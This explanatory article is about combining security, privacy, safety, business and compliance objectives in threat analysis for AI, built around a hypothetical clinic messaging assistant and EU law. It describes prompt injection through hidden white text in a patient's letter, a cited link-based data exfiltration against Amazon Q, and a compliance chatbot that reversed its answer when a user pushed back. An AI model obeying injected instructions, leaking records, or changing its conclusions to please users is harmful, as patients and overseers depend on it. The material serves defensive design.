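# Integrating security, privacy, safety, business and compliance objectives into the threat analysis of AI systems

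## What a threat analysis is and what its five kinds of objectives mean

A threat analysis is a structured process of identifying what can go wrong with a system, rating each problem and deciding what to do about it. Software engineers usually call this threat modelling and developed it mainly to keep attackers out. An artificial intelligence (AI) system needs a wider search because it can injure someone, expose private information, lose money or break a law without being attacked.

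Much of the current practice follows four questions, asked in order. A team starts with "What are we working on?" and moves on to "What can go wrong?" The third question is how the team will respond to each problem, and the last is "Did we do a good job?" Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, defends the exact wording, which he refined between 2006 and 2014. Teams often change the first question to "What are we building?", and he thinks this is a mistake because it leads them to analyse the whole system, including finished parts, where changes cost most. He prefers "What can go wrong?" to a question about threats because people without security training can answer it and it avoids arguments over what a threat is. In answer to the third question, a team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. It can also drop a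 feature. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents, which the company never uses again but must still guard.

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, has a different version of the last question in *What is threat modeling?*, "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack grants that this wording helps beginners, but he worries that it draws attention away from whether a team's analyses improve over the years.

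The four questions don't define what counts as going wrong. The Manifesto defines threat modelling as a search for security and privacy concerns, though it invites anyone who cares about safety to take part. It mentions compliance only as "checkbox compliance", which it ranks below finding and fixing design faults. Shostack notes that people always model threats from some perspective and do it better when they state that perspective. An analyst states it by writing down objectives. An objective is an outcome that the system must achieve or avoid, together with the person or group this protects.

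### An example: the clinic assistant

A hypothetical group of clinics uses an AI assistant to handle patient messages. The clinics receive about 2,000 messages a day, of which 40 are urgent. The assistant sorts the messages by urgency, books appointments and drafts replies. It is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The clinics rent the model from an outside supplier.

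For each message, the assistant reads the text and any attachment, the patient's record and the appointment calendar. It is an AI agent, a system that acts through tools as well as producing text. Its tools let it look up records, reorder the queue and write to the calendar, and these actions take effect immediately. Replies go out only after a staff member has read the draft and pressed send.

The assistant's users are the patients who write in and the receptionists, nurses and doctors who work from the queue. It also affects people who never use it, such as a patient who phones for an appointment the assistant has already given to someone else, or a relative whose illness someone mentions in a message.

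### The five kinds of objectives

Security protects the system. Specialists divide it into confidentiality (only people with permission can read restricted information), integrity (nobody tampers with the system or its data) and availability (authorised people can use the system when they need it). *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows what each means for AI. An attacker who sees only a model's outputs can sometimes infer whether a particular record was in its training data, which breaches confidentiality. Attackers damage integrity by slipping corrupt examples into the training data, and availability by submitting "sponge examples", inputs designed to use as much energy and time as possible.

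Privacy protects the people whom the data describe. NIST's *Getting Started*, an introduction to the Privacy Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists harms ranging from embarrassment and stigma to discrimination, economic loss and physical injury. The agency stresses that good cybersecurity is not enough, since these harms can arise without a security incident. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details*, reports NIST's example of smart electricity meters, which record power use in enough detail to reveal what goes on inside a home. The clinic assistant might infer from a change of medicine and a series of appointments that a patient is pregnant, and mention it in a reply that her family reads, even though every step was authorised.

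NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. NIST (2026) has released a draft successor to the framework that contains this definition, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence". Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adds that a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still cause harm. In her example, the designers of an automated car require it to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids the car to cross into a lane if that would make another driver, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Similarly, an assistant that ranked messages by the symptoms patients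 name could meet its specification and still harm a patient who plays her symptoms down.

Business objectives concern the organisation's own aims and money. For the clinics, these include seeing patients on time, retaining them and not paying staff to redo the assistant's work. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), from COSO, a joint body of five accounting, finance and auditing associations, treats AI as a risk to the reliability of operations, reporting and compliance. One of its concerns is that automation repeats small errors at scale. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin on draft guidance, recommends describing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks.

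Compliance objectives are the organisation's legal duties. They overlap with the other four kinds but are not the same as any of them. The clinics could break a record-keeping rule without harming anyone. Following every rule would not guarantee that they do no harm either, since, as Pogorelec notes, a privacy assessment can uncover problems in an organisation that complies with privacy law.

A harm to one person often becomes a loss for the organisation. NIST connects privacy problems to the cost of noncompliance, lost customers and a damaged reputation, and recommends making this connection so that managers give privacy the same attention as other risks. But an analysis that counts only the organisation's losses leaves out the patient who feels humiliated and never complains, because her harm costs the clinics nothing. Averages can also hide harm to a small group. An assistant that marked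 every message as routine would be right about 98 per cent of them, which might look respectable in a business report, but it would miss all 40 urgent patients.

A loss is an outcome that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable, such as an injury, a leak of records, an outage or a breach of law. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, with or without an attacker. For example, an urgent message in the routine queue is a hazard, and a loss occurs if the patient gets worse before anyone reads it. Khlaaf points out that security specialists reserve "threat" for events that endanger confidentiality, integrity or availability. An analysis of all five kinds of objectives needs a broader definition, in which a threat is any way of defeating an objective. Impact is how bad a loss would be, and likelihood is how probable it is. A measure is anything the clinics do to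 make a threat or hazard less likely or less harmful, and residual risk is the risk that remains afterwards.

### How safety and security differ

People confuse safety and security more than any other pair among the five kinds of objectives, and in Chinese and Russian one word covers both. Qi and colleagues draw four contrasts between them.

One difference between safety and security is what each protects. Safety work tries to stop the system from harming the world, while security work tries to stop hostile people from harming or exploiting the system. This difference explains a long-running disagreement over jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its rules. Critics who say that a jailbroken model's advice on building a bomb is too naive to matter are making a judgement about safety. Security specialists expect the rules to hold, so they count a successful jailbreak as a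 failure regardless of what the model then writes.

The fields also assume different causes of harm. Safety engineers mostly study accidents, while security engineers study adversaries. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters for dangerous text, and Qi and colleagues argue that it is unfair to dismiss these measures because a determined attacker can get past them. The measures do reduce accidental harm, and an analyst should score them separately for accidents and for attacks. In practice, some behavior is hard to classify as either. Some people feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. A patient who has noticed that the words "chest pain" bring a quick answer may deliberately use them to ask about a repeat prescription, though he is hardly an attacker. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a meeting of more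 than 400 participants, counts as incidents both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

A further contrast is mathematical. Let θ stand for the settings of a model, x for an input and h(θ, x) for the harm that follows when the model receives that input. Safety engineers typically look for the θ that minimises

E[h(θ, x)], with x drawn from the ordinary inputs D,

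which is the average harm in normal use. Security engineers look for the θ that minimises

max h(θ, x), over every x in A,

where A is the set of inputs an attacker could choose. The two can give very different answers. Suppose that some odd turn of phrase makes the assistant file an urgent message as routine, and that it occurs by chance in one message in a million. At 2,000 messages a day the clinics would meet it about once in 500 days. An attacker who knows the phrase can cause the failure every time. For the same reason, researchers tend to give up on a defence once a single attack gets through, whereas a measure that halves the number of accidents is plainly worth having.

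Safety and security also differ in governance and liability. Airlines keep aircraft safe through engineering standards and operating procedures, and keep them secure through passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors, with different experts in charge of each. When institutions divide the work this way, one side can be neglected. The US Food and Drug Administration already required medical device makers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues also searched a technical report on one large language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. A word count is crude evidence, since a report can discuss attacks under the heading of safety, but all five mentions of security were general. Liability may differ too. In the United States, a company that released a model without safeguards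 might be liable for the harm the model caused. If the company had followed best practice and a user bypassed its safeguards, the user's actions might break the chain of causation to the company, though the law is far from settled.

Qi and colleagues describe these contrasts as historical tendencies and want anyone who manages AI risk to consider both fields. Khlaaf makes much the same distinction and concludes that safety frameworks suit the harms of AI better than threat modelling does. The two fields can also conflict, because a measure for one objective can damage another. For example, training a model to withstand attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. More often the fields depend on each other, because an attacker who takes control of a system can make it hurt people.

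### Why AI systems bring the objectives together

That dependence is much stronger in AI systems than in most older software. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* attributes this to three properties.

An AI model can produce different results from the same input on different occasions, so an analyst has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare and severe failures. Models also work less well in some languages and dialects, so a patient who writes in one of them may get a worse ranking even if nobody intends harm. COSO concludes that an organisation should treat a generative model's output as a claim to check, whereas it could trust an older rule-based program to carry out its rules.

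If someone types "cancel all appointments" in the comments box of a conventional booking form, the form stores the words as a comment. A language model, however, receives the clinics' instructions, the patient's message and the attachment as one stream of text, and developers have trained it to be helpful and to comply. It may therefore act on a sentence meant only as information. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

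Agents act through tools and keep information in memory. A misreading that would once have produced a bad paragraph can now change a calendar or fetch a record, and one component can pass the error to the next. Microsoft reports that many teams see AI systems fail in the gaps between components more than at their obvious boundaries. This is in tension with Shostack's advice that each team should concentrate on the part it is working on. He acknowledges that some threats appear only when one looks at the whole system, but warns that a wider view produces fewer findings a team can act on. At the clinics, the teams that run the calendar and the message queue could each do a sound analysis and still miss what the assistant can do with both.

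Microsoft lists users' safety and trust among the things to protect, alongside sensitive data and the integrity of instructions and actions. It wants analysts to consider attacks as well as accidental misuse, including users' habit of accepting wrong answers because they are hard to spot. It also advises teams to decide early what the system must never do, whatever the benefit. Such an objective is a hard limit, meaning that nobody may trade it against other objectives.

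Accepting or transferring a risk is an ordinary answer to Shostack's question about what to do, so Microsoft's guidance overstates the contrast with the past when it says that traditional threat modelling assumes engineers can remove risk completely. AI does add residual risk from the model's own variability, which careful programming cannot reduce to zero.

### One hidden instruction

Suppose a patient sends the clinics a message asking for a repeat prescription, with a letter attached. Near the bottom of the letter, white text on the white page instructs the assistant to put the message at the top of the queue, book all of today's remaining appointments in the sender's name, and add another named patient's latest test results to the reply. A receptionist would see only a blank margin, but the assistant reads the hidden text along with everything else and follows the instructions.

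Security has already failed, because someone outside the clinics now decides what the assistant does. The privacy failure begins when the assistant looks up the other patient's results and copies them into the draft, and it is complete when a busy nurse, used to drafts that need no changes, presses send. The person who receives them may be a former partner or an employer. Safety is at risk when one of the day's 40 urgent patients writes in with chest pain and the calendar shows no free appointment. This is a hazard, and it may lead to an injury if he waits until tomorrow. The clinics' business suffers because doctors sit idle through appointments that nobody attends, staff spend the afternoon undoing the bookings, and some patients go elsewhere when they hear what happened. Compliance is also at stake because the clinics have legal duties over health records, and sending a record to a stranger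 can breach those duties even if the stranger deletes it unread.

The leak, at least, has a close precedent. Qi and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration against Q, Amazon's AI assistant for businesses, in which planted text made the model produce a web link. A user who clicked it would have sent the chat history to the attacker.

The same problem can arise at the clinics without an attacker, so an analyst who looks only for attackers will miss some of its causes. For example, a patient might attach a genuine but months-old hospital letter containing the sentence "Please give this patient the next available appointment." The assistant could obey that too, and give away the appointment that the man with chest pain needed.

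## Writing down the objectives, legal duties included

The man with chest pain loses his appointment whether the cause is a hidden instruction or an out-of-date letter. An analysis that starts from that loss can find both causes, and the people who would suffer a loss can usually describe it best.

### From a loss to an objective

The analyst starts by listing the stakeholders, meaning everyone who could lose something if the assistant fails, or even if it works as designed. They include patients who write in, staff, managers, the model's supplier and the authorities that enforce the law, though the last two have less to lose than a patient. People who never use the assistant are also stakeholders but easier to forget, especially patients who phone because they have no internet connection or write the local language badly.

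Each group is then asked what outcome would be unacceptable, however useful the assistant was in other ways. A nurse might describe a message about chest pain that arrived at nine in the morning and went unread until four in the afternoon. A man who always books by phone might object if the appointments were all taken before the phone lines opened. Neither needs to know about AI to answer. People who never use a system seldom come to a workshop about it, so someone has to reach them through patient groups and interpreters, or ask the receptionists who take their calls.

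The analyst turns each answer into an objective with five entries: the people it protects, the loss, a threshold, an owner, and a note on whether it is a hard limit or negotiable.

"Urgent patients should get prompt attention" is too vague to be an objective because no result would show that the clinics had failed. A better objective is that a clinician reads at least 999 in every 1,000 urgent messages within 30 minutes. With 40 urgent messages a day, that allows one late reading every 25 days. Because the objective states a number, doctors who think this is too many can object before anyone is harmed.

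The threshold also determines how much testing the clinics need. Suppose the assistant files a fraction p of urgent messages as routine, and the clinics test it on n urgent messages drawn at random from past traffic. If the failures are independent, the chance that the test reveals none of them is

(1 − p)^n.

For p = 1/1,000, this chance drops below 5 per cent only when n reaches about 3,000, which is 75 days of urgent messages. A threshold of one in 10,000 would take about two years of messages. If collecting that many is impractical, the clinics can add a threshold that doesn't depend on the assistant's accuracy, such as having a person look at every message within four hours. The calculation covers only accidents, since an attacker does not pick messages at random.

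The owner should be a named role with the authority to spend money on the objective or to switch the assistant off. The clinics' data protection officer is a poor choice to own the privacy objectives, because European law requires that role to be independent and advisory, which conflicts with making the decisions.

Some hard limits forbid an action that good design can prevent. If the assistant has no tool for sending replies, a person must send every one, and anyone can confirm this by checking the assistant's permissions. Other hard limits concern outcomes that no design can rule out, such as an urgent message being read late. These limits have a threshold above zero, and no saving of time or money justifies exceeding it. Teams should set few hard limits, because when two conflict, neither can be relaxed to resolve the conflict.

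### Where to begin the list

Published methods start in different places, and each starting point leaves something out.

PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, is a seven-stage method developed by the security consultants Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana. In the first stage, before turning to the technology and the attacks, the team writes down what the application is for, which security and compliance requirements apply to it, and what the business would lose if it failed. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers, recommends a similar start in a 2025 white paper. In its five-step process, the team begins with business objectives such as customer trust or entry into a new market, and asks senior executives to agree on the scope. This helps the analysis get a budget and someone with the power to act on it.

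In the white paper's running example, a bank names two objectives, higher profits and privacy compliance. When it later finds that its fraud detection system still exceeds its tolerance for privacy breaches, it spreads the system across several cloud providers. This protects against outages but has no obvious benefit for privacy, and it may create more places from which data can leak. Giving the privacy objective its own loss and threshold would have exposed the mismatch between the risk and the response. The white paper's example of a risk boundary, "zero tolerance for privacy breaches", is little help because no test can show that the bank has met it. Business objectives can also overlook the harm to customers whose legitimate payments the system blocks.

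Microsoft starts with assets and with actions the system must never take. It warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, although failures there do the most lasting damage. It also advises a team that cannot defend a feature without unacceptable harm to rethink the feature. "Never" rules are easy to turn into permissions that bar the assistant from sending a reply, cancelling another patient's appointment or opening a record other than the sender's. But these rules only forbid actions, so they don't cover the assistant's most dangerous failure, which is leaving a message where nobody looks.

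The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has been experimenting with starting from harms. W3C's *From Brussels to Geneva* (2026) explains that its staff had already analysed the security and privacy of digital credentials, such as identity documents held on a phone, but felt that something was still missing. A credential system can be secure, protect privacy and work as designed, and still shut people out of a public service because they cannot get the credential. The team therefore starts from adverse effects on people and society and works backwards to the features of the technology, its design or its deployment that could cause them. It then adds the threats it finds to the ordinary threat model.

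At the clinics, the harm might be that a man without internet access waits a week longer for an appointment than his neighbour. Working backwards, the analyst finds that the assistant books appointments all night while the phone lines are closed. The threat is that no appointments are left for people who call at half past eight, and the clinics can deal with it by holding some back. An analyst who started from a list of attacks or assets would probably miss this. W3C has used the results of a 2026 workshop in Berlin in its threat model for decentralised credentials, so the method can produce threats that engineers will accept. This evidence comes from experience rather than a controlled comparison. The method also has no natural stopping point, since almost any technology can harm someone somehow.

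Attackers' goals are a fourth starting point. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, list 19 of them and break them down into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. They suggest choosing among the goals by business priorities, appetite for risk, industry, legal obligations and the system's architecture. The clinics would probably pick these:

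- "Goal hijacking", which covers the hidden instruction in the letter.
- "Data privacy violations", which covers the theft of another patient's results.
- "Availability abuse", which includes running up the bill for the model as well as putting it out of action.
- "Harmful / misleading / inaccurate content", which includes unauthorised medical advice. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can produce harmful content without an attack.

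The analyst has to restate each attacker goal as an objective to prevent it, so "goal hijacking" becomes the objective that outsiders cannot control the queue or the calendar. Citing the goals by name is also safer than citing them by number, because OB-005 is "System Manipulation" in the report's discussion of European law but "Persistence" in its full list.

The best starting point for the clinics is harms to people, because the other starting points can miss them. STPA, a method from safety engineering, likewise begins with a list of losses. The clinics can then add business aims and "never" rules, and go through the attackers' goals last to look for gaps.

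### Legal duties as inputs

The law adds objectives that no stakeholder may think to mention. Suppose the clinics are in the European Union, where three laws matter most.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose data an organisation uses. Article 32 requires security that fits the risk to those people's rights and freedoms, so a leak that does the clinics little harm can still count as serious. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of data that is likely to create a high risk, and lists large-scale use of health data as one such case. The assessment must cover the risks, the measures against them, and whether the use is necessary and proportionate.

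The AI Act applies its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. The provider is the organisation that develops or commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's use, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand, and must be able to judge the residual risk acceptable. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness against errors and faults, and cybersecurity, including protection against attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data.

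Article 27 concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Before first use, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must work out which groups the system might harm, how staff will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. If the clinics built the assistant themselves on a rented model, they are probably both provider and deployer.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices on the EU market. Annex I lists the security properties a product must have, such as protection from unauthorised access, and the manufacturer's duties in handling vulnerabilities. The clinics only use the product, so they have no duties under the Act, but they can ask the supplier for evidence of compliance. The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own law.

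The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. There is now one date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and another for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices.

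| Duty | Who must act | What the analysis must establish | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Clinics, and suppliers that process data for them | Whether security fits the risk to people | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Clinics | Whether the use of data is necessary and proportionate, and what risks it creates | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Provider of a high-risk system | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, and whether the residual risk is acceptable | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
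| AI Act, Article 15 | Provider of a high-risk system | Whether accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are adequate | Same dates as Article 9 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Certain deployers of Annex III systems | Which groups the use could harm, and how | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Manufacturer | Cybersecurity risks of the product and how to handle vulnerabilities | December 2027 (duties to report incidents and exploited vulnerabilities: September 2026) |

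The high-risk rules will apply to systems already in service on the relevant AI Act date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The clinics would be unwise to rely on this exemption, since switching to a newer model might count as a significant change. Whatever the assistant's class, the clinics must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

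The amended Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers, including the model's supplier, on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. If a clinic adapts a finished AI system instead of a bare model, and the change makes the system high-risk, the original provider normally has to cooperate, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change. The clinics should therefore check the terms for such an exclusion before they build.

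Much of the technical detail is still missing. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one developed at the European Commission's request and published in the EU's Official Journal, can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 one harmonised standard on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

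Voluntary frameworks can help in the meantime, though they don't bring that legal presumption. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Chang and colleagues consider it a sound basis for strategy but too general for everyday threat modelling. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI across an organisation. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001.

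### Is the assistant an emergency triage system?

Annex III includes systems for emergency healthcare patient triage, which means deciding which patients need attention first. Whether the assistant is one of these systems depends on its intended purpose.

The clinics could argue that it doesn't. They don't run an emergency department, 98 per cent of their messages are not urgent, and they could tell patients to phone the emergency number instead of writing. But picking out the 40 urgent messages is the most important thing the assistant does, and a notice on a website will not stop people with chest pain from writing. The clinics' own written objective that a clinician must read urgent messages within 30 minutes is also good evidence that they intend the assistant to perform triage.

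The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are the best available guide to such questions. They are not binding and will not be when final, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

Two points in the draft would weaken the clinics' case. Having a nurse check the assistant's ranking would not change the assistant's classification, because human involvement does not change what a system is for, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*. And if one module serves a purpose listed in Annex III, the whole system becomes high-risk, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*. The urgency ranking could therefore make the booking and drafting functions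 high-risk too.

Article 6(3) exempts systems that fall within Annex III but pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) reports that the draft includes examples of such systems. The clinics probably cannot use the exemption, because it never covers a system that profiles people. Under European law, profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's health, and the assistant comes close to that when it reads a record to judge urgency. A provider that relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system.

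A separate entry in Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for services, including healthcare. In its online examples, the European Commission treats a system as high-risk if it selects people for screening and judges their eligibility. The Commission places a system that only identifies people who need preventive care outside the entry, but adds a proviso about using its output to set priorities. The assistant does not judge eligibility, but it does set priorities, so clinics that work for a public authority should check this entry.

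Software that guides decisions about diagnosis or treatment may also be a medical device. If it then needs an independent assessment before going on the market, it can become high-risk through Annex I, which has the later date. If a system falls under both annexes, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the medical device law. The clinics should plan for the earlier date, 2 December 2027, so that they are ready whichever date applies, and get legal advice on the triage question well before then.

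### Which assessments can share work

All these duties require a description of the system, an account of the data it uses, a list of threats and a list of measures. The clinics can write each of these once. A 2026 EU regulation encourages this by letting a deployer reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment, or refer to them, in the fundamental rights assessment under Article 27. The regulation also confirms that companies can assess AI risks within their existing risk management systems, and the Commission must publish guidance by August 2027 on doing this under product safety laws. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers that part.

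The questions still differ, so answering one will not always answer another. A security analysis of the patient record covers how to keep intruders out. The data protection assessment must also cover whether the assistant needs the whole record to rank a message. That assessment concentrates on the people whose data the clinics process, so it could miss the man who phones and finds no appointment left. The rights assessment should include him, because it covers the groups that the system's use is likely to affect. Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act would not show that the assistant is accurate, either, since an assistant that resists every attack could still misfile one urgent message in ten.

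The GDPR requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, where appropriate. Interviews with patients can therefore both identify losses for the threat analysis and provide evidence for the legal file. The clinics can keep all the objectives in one register, with a column for legal duties, as long as they answer each legal question separately.

### Two studies of compliance in practice

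*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that gives some idea of the work involved in connecting threats to legal duties. The pilot took place at Clone Systems, a small security firm in Cyprus whose product watches customers' computers for signs of attack and uses a language model to choose how to respond to alerts. Six engineers began the pilot in October 2025. They defined the product's boundary, registered its components, collected evidence, mapped risks to the Act, listed the gaps and produced reports for management.

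To find threats, the engineers divided the product into four components and applied three established security methods. None of these methods covered the dangers specific to the language model, such as unsafe autonomous actions, gradual changes in behaviour, or manipulation through prompts, so the engineers took those from a catalogue of AI controls. They then matched each threat to a duty in Annex I. For example, they matched broken login checks to the duty to protect against unauthorised access.

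The pilot identified 30 risks and linked them to 65 controls (protective measures) and to 27 of the 42 objectives the team's software lists for the Act. Four of the risks concerned AI and autonomous operation and needed 14 controls. Most of the gaps were in documentation, where a protection existed but nobody had approved the policy behind it or filed the evidence. The most expensive mistake was changing the product's boundary partway through.

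The engineers matched the model's unsafe actions to a duty to minimise negative impact, which looks doubtful because that item in Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act concerns the availability of services on other devices and networks. An assistant that fills a day's calendar with false bookings would fit it just as badly. The Act is about cybersecurity, and harm to patients belongs under Article 9 of the AI Act. The study is also limited to one product, its lead author works for the company that makes it, and no outside auditor checked the result. Koutidis and colleagues expect their procedure, but not their numbers, to transfer to other companies, and they accept that a completed mapping does not guarantee conformity.

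Organisations without legal staff may turn to online tools. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 tools meant to show how the AI Act applies to a system. Ten covered prohibited practices and the high-risk classification (Articles 5 and 6), but far fewer covered the work that follows classification. Each of Articles 9 to 15, which include risk management and cybersecurity, was covered by only four or five tools. Three covered the fundamental rights assessment.

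The researchers also tested eight questionnaire tools on six invented systems and analysed the 48 resulting reports. On average, 65 per cent of a report's sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". The rate in collections of scientific writing is about 13 to 23 per cent, though there is good reason to be more cautious in legal advice. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 (76 per cent) gave no instruction that a reader could carry out, under a strict definition of instruction. The share falls to 15 per cent if statements of legal duties count as instructions.

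None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance", which is plausible, although they studied the tools and not the people who use them. A checker might be a reasonable first step for the clinics on the triage question, but it would be a poor basis for their final answer, especially if nobody has updated its dates since July 2026.

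### Does compliance displace protection?

Critics of compliance work say it takes time that would be better spent protecting people. The Clone Systems pilot partly supports them, because its engineers concluded that the priority was approving policies and collecting evidence rather than adding controls. ISACA considers walking through a real breach often more enlightening than an audit or a compliance checklist. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

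But a missing document can be a sign of missing protection. The Clone Systems team rehearsed the Act's procedure for reporting an attack, which gives manufacturers 24 hours to send an early warning. The team found that only one person had an account on the reporting portal, and that nobody had prepared a message for customers or written down how to get legal approval. Each of these gaps could have caused a delay in a real attack, and the team fixed them within a week. The team also had to show that it had tested the switch that turns off the language model, a test that protects customers even if no auditor reads about it.

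The law can also add objectives that would not come from the clinics' accounts. Without a duty to consider the groups affected, the clinics might never write an objective for the man who can't get through by phone.

Neither study measured whether compliance work led to fewer attacks or injuries, so the dispute is unresolved. The clinics can still guard against the danger by writing down, next to each legal duty, the loss it is meant to prevent. If the paperwork is complete but the loss is still just as likely, they have more to do. If they can't name any loss, they should meet the duty as cheaply as they can and not count it as protection.

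### The clinics' objectives

The table below lists eight objectives for the clinics. The thresholds are invented, and real clinics would set their own with the people named in the second column.

| Objective | Who it protects | Unacceptable loss | Threshold | Owner | Hard limit? | Main legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Urgent messages get quick attention | Patients with urgent symptoms, whatever language they write in | Injury or death after a delay | A clinician reads 999 in 1,000 within 30 minutes, in every language group; a person sees every message within four hours | Medical director | Yes | AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 |
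| 2. Records stay with people entitled to see them | Every patient with a record | A stranger reads a patient's results | The assistant can open only the sender's record | Head of IT security | Yes | GDPR, Article 32 |
| 3. Replies do not reveal what the assistant has inferred | Patients and their relatives | Stigma or conflict at home | No such disclosure in a monthly sample of 500 drafts | Head of patient services | No, but only a patient's safety can outweigh it | GDPR, Article 35 |
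| 4. Outsiders cannot control the queue or calendar | Patients waiting for care | False bookings take the day's appointments | At most one booking per message, in the sender's name only | Head of IT security | Yes | AI Act, Article 15 |
| 5. People who phone keep fair access | Patients who never use the assistant | No appointment for those who cannot write in | Callers wait at most one day longer than writers, on average | Practice manager | No | AI Act, Article 27 |
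| 6. The clinics can work without the assistant | Patients and staff | A backlog during an outage | Staff switch to an ordinary inbox within 15 minutes | Operations manager | No | GDPR, Article 32 |
| 7. The assistant saves staff time | Staff and the clinics' finances | Staff redo the assistant's work | Staff rewrite fewer than one draft in ten | Finance director | No | None |
| 8. Legal assessments are complete and current | Patients, and the clinics themselves | A fine or an order to stop using the assistant | Data protection assessment finished before launch; AI Act file ready by 2 December 2027 | Compliance manager | Yes | All of the above |

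## Choosing between one joint analysis and several linked ones

The seven owners of the eight objectives in the clinics' register now have to organise the search for threats. In a joint analysis, one team traces every kind of loss through one model of the system. In linked analyses, specialists work separately and exchange results at agreed points. In an extended security analysis, which takes less work, the head of IT security adds questions about safety, privacy and the other objectives to the analysis she would do anyway.

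A joint analysis is most useful when one action can cause several kinds of loss. The assistant's bookings affect urgent patients, people who phone and the staff's workload, so a team that studies bookings once can see all these effects together. The main drawback is the time it takes. Six half-day workshops with all seven owners would take 21 working days of staff time, excluding the write-up, and the team would also need someone who knows the method. Joint analyses tend to fail by being shallow. The team lists many problems, but nobody in the room knows enough about web forms to see how an attacker would misuse one.

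Linked analyses suit an organisation that already has good specialists, because each group can keep its own methods and choose how much detail to go into. They require fewer large meetings, but each group has to describe the system, and someone has to keep the descriptions consistent. When they fail, it is usually because the groups share information too late. For example, the security team might add a login step in March, and the nurses might not learn until May that patients with chest pain are giving up when asked to log in.

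An extended security analysis can start at once, since the security team already has diagrams, tools and a budget. Engineers at Clone Systems took this approach when they added a catalogue of AI controls to three security methods. Extending a security analysis is reasonable for a system that can do little damage unless someone attacks it, such as a search tool for a company's public documents. It tends to miss harm that no attacker causes, as with the out-of-date hospital letter.

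### STPA, step by step

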